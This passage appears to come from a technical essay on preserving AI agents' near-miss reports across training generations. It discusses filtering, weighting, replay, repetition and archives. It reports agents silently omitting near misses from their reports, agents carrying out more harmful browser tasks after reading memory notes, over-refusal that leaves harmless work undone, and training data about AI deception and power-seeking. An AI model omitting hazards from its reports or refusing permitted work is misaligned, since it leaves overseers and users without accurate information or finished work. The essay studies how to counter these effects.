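The reporting rate stops changing when $r = q/m$. In the case where agents reported 20 of 2,000 near misses, $m$ is 2%, so reserving 0.1% of the training weight raises reporting to only about 5%. Reserving 1% raises it to 34% after one generation, 43% after two, and eventually 50%.

If $q$ is larger than $m$, reporting rises towards 100%, but the training data then contain more reports than the real rate of near misses would justify. A model that learned how often to report but not when would start to report near misses that never happened.

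The developer can also give silent traces less weight in training. Dropping all 1,980 of them removes 2% of the data and leaves only examples in which agents report the near miss. It also removes most examples of agents handling a near miss well in other respects. The developer could instead use the evidence in the tool results to add the missing sentence to each silent trace.

### Methods from image classification

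Researchers developed two older methods for image collections in which some classes have thousands of pictures and others a handful. Class-balanced loss, which Cui and colleagues proposed in 2019, assumes that each further example of a class adds less information than the one before. It gives a class with $n$ examples a weight proportional to

$$\frac{1-\beta}{1-\beta^{n}}$$

where $\beta$ is a setting just below 1. At $\beta = 0.9999$, a class of 20 reports gets about 500 times the weight of the other 99,980 traces, so the reports make up 9% of the training weight. That suits a classifier that must recognize every class, but it is far too much for an agent that should rarely have a near miss to report.

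Logit adjustment, which Menon and colleagues described in 2020, corrects the scores a model gives each class by the logarithm of the class's frequency. If an agent made one explicit choice between reporting and staying silent, adding $\log(1/s)$ to the log-odds of reporting would cancel the filter without repetition. A language model has no single score for that choice, because it can begin a warning in many ways. Both methods fit more naturally in the classifier that finds the warnings, since it has a fixed list of classes and one of them is rare.

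### Weighting real traces against model-written ones

Some researchers have studied weights that depend on who produced a record, without looking at its content. In He, Xu and Cheng (2025), in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*, each round of training uses $n$ new real records and $m$ synthetic ones from the previous model. The average of the real records gets a weight $w$ and the average of the synthetic ones $1-w$. Suppose the model only has to estimate the mean of a bell curve with a variance of 1. The new error combines the noise in the real records, the noise in the synthetic records and the error inherited from the last model:

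$$E_t = \frac{w^2}{n} + (1-w)^2\left(E_{t-1}+\frac{1}{m}\right)$$

If $\rho = n/m$ is the ratio of real to synthetic records, the long-run error is smallest at

$$w^* = \frac{\sqrt{\rho^2+4\rho}-\rho}{2}$$

When the amounts are equal, $w^*$ is about 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. He, Xu and Cheng derived the same expression for a broad family of regression models and for estimates that assume no particular distribution, and checked it on simulated data and one real tabular dataset.

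For 5,000 real traces and 100,000 synthetic ones, $w^*$ is 0.2, so each real trace should count five times as much as a synthetic one. The long-run error is then 20% of what the newest real traces would give alone, compared with 51% if the developer pools the data without weighting. *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (2025) extends the analysis to models with more parameters than data, where the best weight on real data was at least one half in every setting. This agrees in direction with the medical study's advice to keep at least half of the data real.

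These weights minimize average error, and they assume that the synthetic records are a fair sample of what the previous model writes. Filtered traces are not. If selection reduces warnings by a factor $s$ in every round, their share of the training data settles at this fraction of the real rate:

$$\frac{w}{1-(1-w)\,s}$$

With $s = 0.5$ and $w = 0.2$, warnings settle at a third of their real rate, compared with an eleventh if the data were pooled. So the golden-ratio formula helps, but the developer still has to correct for the filter.

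*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) is more pessimistic. It treats synthetic data as any data whose distribution differs from the real one, and concludes that weighting can't generally prevent collapse unless it removes all but a vanishing proportion of such data. Filtered traces probably fit this description better than the fair samples in the golden-ratio analysis. The minimum amount of human data needed is also unsettled. *Preventing Model Collapse* (Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) argues that an earlier lower bound can become meaningless for very large models because it measures distance in a way that doesn't suit probabilities. It derives a new guarantee with a different required ratio.

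The developer must also know which records are real. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) describes telling real data from synthetic data as a daunting problem. This is easier with agent traces because the harness can log whether a person, a tool or the model produced each message. However, a person may paste in text that a model wrote.

### Replaying, rewriting and labeling old warnings

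A developer can save the original warnings and add them to every later training set. If the archive holds $A$ reports and selection keeps a fraction $s$ of the new ones, the expected number in each training set settles at $A/(1-s)$. With 20 archived reports and $s = 1/2$, that is 40. Even when $s = 0$, the 20 originals remain. This gives warnings the main benefit of accumulation without requiring the developer to train on every old trace.

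An archive can go out of date, though. Once the engineer renames her database, the warning about its name is wrong, and replaying it trains later models to treat a safe server as dangerous. The developer may also have to delete some records. He, Xu and Cheng cite California's privacy law, which lets users ask platforms to limit how long they keep personal information, as one reason old data may be unavailable. Repeats also add up if a developer keeps training the same model, since five copies in each of ten generations amount to 50 exposures.

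A model could rewrite a report instead of copying it, turning the engineer's near miss into several others, each with a different server, tool and misleading name. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of variety on a large scale in *Alignment Pretraining*. They had models write about 2,800 documents for each of 2,671 scenarios, ranging from news articles to movie plots, that showed AI systems behaving well when a lot was at stake. These documents made up about 1% of the data used to train other models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. On questions drawn from the scenarios, models trained with these documents chose the worse of two actions 9% of the time, compared with 45% for models trained without them. On 1,503 questions without matching documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%.

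That is encouraging for habits such as reporting near misses, but the test used short questions with two options and thousands of documents per scenario, far more than a developer could safely write from 20 reports. A model that rewrites warnings may also drop the unusual details that make them useful. The developer can check that each rewritten version names a cause and that the rewritten tool results show that cause.

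A label marking a record as a near miss helps the developer find and weight it, and can also be included in the training text. Korbak and colleagues proposed a version of this in 2023, called conditional training, in which a marker before each passage shows whether people would approve of it, and developers later prompt the model for the approved kind. With warnings, a model may learn to warn only after the marker. A "near-miss report" label should therefore come after the agent's decision to report, because in real use nobody will tell the agent in advance that something is about to go wrong.

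### What repetition does to a model

Repeating a small set of records can damage a model's general ability. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained models on 100 billion tokens, 10% of which came from repeating a small sample. When they repeated 0.1% of the data 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters performed about as well as one half its size. Repeating the sample a few times or very many times did little harm, and the damage peaked in between, around the point where the model memorized the sample.

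Repeating data did the most damage to models' ability to copy text from earlier in the input. With 3% of the tokens repeated the most harmful number of times, models copied only as well as models a third their size, but their general error was no higher than that of models 15% smaller. Agents need this ability to reproduce file and database names exactly.

*Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) found that the most damaging combination of sample size and repeats depends on the size of the model. A simple linear regression with duplicated records produced the same kind of peak, so the cause may lie in the statistics of duplicates and have little to do with how language models work. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models with up to a billion parameters, on sets they repeated in full.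 In its simplest form, their formula adds a penalty to the model's error of

$$P \cdot R \cdot \frac{N_p}{U}$$

where $R$ is the number of extra passes over the data, $N_p$ the number of parameters, $U$ the number of unique tokens and $P$ a constant. Larger models and smaller datasets therefore suffer more from each repeat. Stronger weight decay, a setting that keeps a model's parameters small, cut $P$ by about 70%.

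Repeating warnings is safer because they are a small part of a much larger mixture. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), the best number of repeats for a small target set within a mixture reached 15 to 20, compared with a rule of thumb of fewer than four for a dataset used alone. Larger models overfitted sooner but still performed better. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) offers a way to choose the number using a small model. A repeat count that doesn't cause overfitting in that model is unlikely to do so in a larger one trained on the same number of tokens per parameter.

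In the running example, if a trace averages 5,000 tokens, the 20 reports contain 100,000 tokens, and five copies of each make up 0.1% of a 500-million-token training set. Hernandez and colleagues tested training sets with 3% or more repeated data, so serious damage to general ability seems unlikely at 0.1%.

The same 0.1% would be much riskier in pretraining, because a run of 200 billion tokens would repeat the 20 reports about 2,000 times. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) reports that for very small collections, even a 0.1% share led to excessive repetition, overfitting and worse results after later training. Adding the collection late, as 1% of the final 20 billion tokens, could still work better than leaving it out of pretraining. Tice and colleagues also found that late additions worked. When the good examples appeared only in an extra billion tokens at the end of pretraining, the final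 model chose the worse action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when they ran through all of pretraining.

Repetition also makes a model more likely to reproduce training text, including private details. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) describes repetition as one of the strongest influences on this, and notes that sampling many answers can recover a passage that doesn't appear in the model's most probable answer. Near-miss reports contain many sensitive details, such as the names of live databases, so the developer should replace those details before repeating the reports.

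### Refusals and mistaken objections

Records of refusals can make agents stop too often. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that keep notes on past tasks and read the relevant ones before starting a new task. The models' weights never changed. Notes from only harmless tasks made the agents less safe. In a test of harmful browser tasks, GPT-4o carried out 37% without the notes and 50% with them.

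Zhao and colleagues then added notes from 50 harmful tasks in each of two environments. Some agents received only notes of refusals, some only notes of compliance, and some a mixture. Compliance notes led to more harmful actions. Refusal notes kept harmful actions low, but the agents also completed fewer harmless tasks. In the household tests, agents with mixed notes fell between the other two groups on both measures. The paper plots these results as curves but doesn't give effect sizes.

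Training on refusals might have a similar drawback, but the experiment doesn't test that. The danger also depends on the type of warning. An agent that reports a near miss still finishes the job, so too many reports give the engineer more to read, while too many escalations leave her with unfinished work. The developer can pair each escalation with a similar task in which the agent was right to carry on, so that the successor can learn to tell the two apart.

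Weighting also strengthens mistaken warnings. If 12 of 20 objections are sound and 8 are mistaken, a weight of 5 makes them count as 60 and 40. The proportion is the same, but a successor model will object to more good plans as well as more bad ones. Checking the objections first would fix this if people could tell which were sound.

A plan's outcome is a poor guide to whether an objection to it was sound. An objection to a plan with a one-in-ten chance of disaster may be completely sound, even though the plan will succeed nine times in ten. If the developer upweights only objections that later events confirmed, nine out of ten sound objections of this kind get no extra weight, and successor models learn to object only to near-certain failures. Reviewers should therefore judge an objection by what the agent knew when it objected, preferably without knowing how the plan turned out.

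### Accounts of misconduct

A warning often describes something going wrong, and a successor model might learn the mistake along with the warning. Tice and colleagues tested a strong form of this concern by adding documents about AI systems that deceive people or seek power, again as about 1% of the training data. The models chose the worse action more often on questions that matched the documents (51%, up from 45%), but not on other questions. After further training to make the models helpful and safe, the model trained on these documents chose the worse action less often than the one trained without them.

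So the danger looks modest compared with the benefit of good examples, at least in these tests. Many of the good examples described an AI system that considered a harmful action and rejected it. Tice and colleagues suggest that this may be why adding them worked better than filtering out discussion of AI, which reduced the rate only from 45% to 31%. A near-miss report has a similar structure when it describes both the mistake and the correction. However, adding the good examples lowered average scores on seven ability tests by two to four percentage points.

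The engineer's trace also includes the script that picked the wrong database. The developer can keep that step in the trace but give it a training weight of zero, so that the successor model sees it as context without being trained to reproduce it.

Two ways to address the remaining risk are conditional training, which marks the bad passages as bad, and inoculation prompting. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that were both in Spanish and in capital letters. When they put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before the training examples and removed it afterwards, the model answered new questions in English, often still in capitals. They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training changes the model's general behavior less.

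They used the same method on models that become broadly malicious after learning to write insecure code. An instruction describing the model as malicious greatly reduced the broader malicious behavior, while the model still learned to write insecure code. However, some other instructions still brought out the malicious behavior, and in the GPT-4.1 experiment, suppressing Spanish also weakened the model's trained habit of writing in capitals. A second paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that instructions that elicit the bad behavior more strongly also suppress it better after training.

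If developers collect near-miss reports by instructing agents to report every near miss, and keep that instruction in the training traces, they may therefore be inoculating the successor model against reporting. It would then report near misses only when told to. None of these experiments tested reporting, but removing the instruction from some or all of the traces is an easy precaution.

### An archive outside the model

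A developer can also store warnings where agents can search them, instead of training on them. Before deleting old databases, an agent would look up earlier problems with deletions and find the report about the misleading name. One record is enough for this, whereas a model may need ten or more examples to learn anything from training. The record keeps its details, remains available to every new model, and is easy to correct when the engineer renames the database. A developer can't easily remove one report from a trained model.

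The archive works only if the agent searches it, finds the right record and acts on it. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, agents read the three most relevant notes before each task. If 20 warnings share an archive with 100,000 accounts of successful work, a search for how to delete backups will probably return three successful deletions. Although each note in the study was harmless, reading the notes led the agents to take harmful actions more often, and retrieving more notes made them less safe. When the researchers replaced the notes with an equally long expansion of the standing instructions, the rate of harmful actions stayed close to its original level, so the content of the notes caused the increase. Warnings therefore need their own archive or a guaranteed place in the search results.

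An archive preserves particular warnings but doesn't teach an agent to write new ones. If successor models stop reporting near misses, the archive receives no new records, and its warnings gradually go out of date as people fix the hazards they describe. Training can preserve the habit of reporting but is bad at preserving a single remark about one database.

### A choice for the engineer's case

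Consider a developer who fine-tunes each successor from the same base model on 100,000 traces. Assume that 200 of the traces contain near misses, that agents reported 20 of them, and that reviewers who prefer clean final reports have set $s$ at 0.5 for the reports, while silent traces pass at the ordinary rate. People have confirmed the 20 reports, and a program that searches tool results finds 60% of the silent near misses. If each successor learns the weighted mix exactly, the options compare as follows:

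| Treatment | Reports, after weighting | Silent near misses | Successor reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 180 | 5% |
| Weight of $1/s$ | 20 | 180 | 10% |
| 0.1% of training weight reserved | 100 | 180 | 36% |
| 0.1% reserved, silent traces removed where found | 100 | 72 | 58% |

The last option is the best under these assumptions. The developer exempts the 20 reports from selection and includes five versions of each, the original with names changed and four rewrites with different servers and tools. Together they make up 0.1% of the training set, with no exact repeats. The original reports also go into an archive that agents must search before they delete anything. Escalations need their own reserved share, with a matching example of justified persistence for each.

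The extra weight should be temporary. If the successor meets 200 near misses and reports 58% of them, it produces about 116 reports, already more than 0.1% of the traces. If the developer then stops adding rewrites but still exempts reports from selection and removes the silent traces the program finds, the next successor would report about 78% of near misses. Staged tests, including some without hazards, would show whether real models come close to these figures and whether false alarms are rising.

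The result depends heavily on the program that searches the tool results. If the program found none of the silent near misses, the first successor would report 36%. Reaching 58% by weighting alone would take about 250 weighted reports, or 12 to 13 versions of each original, which would increase the risk of memorization and of passing on errors in the rewrites. A developer with limited time would do better to improve the search than to raise the weight.
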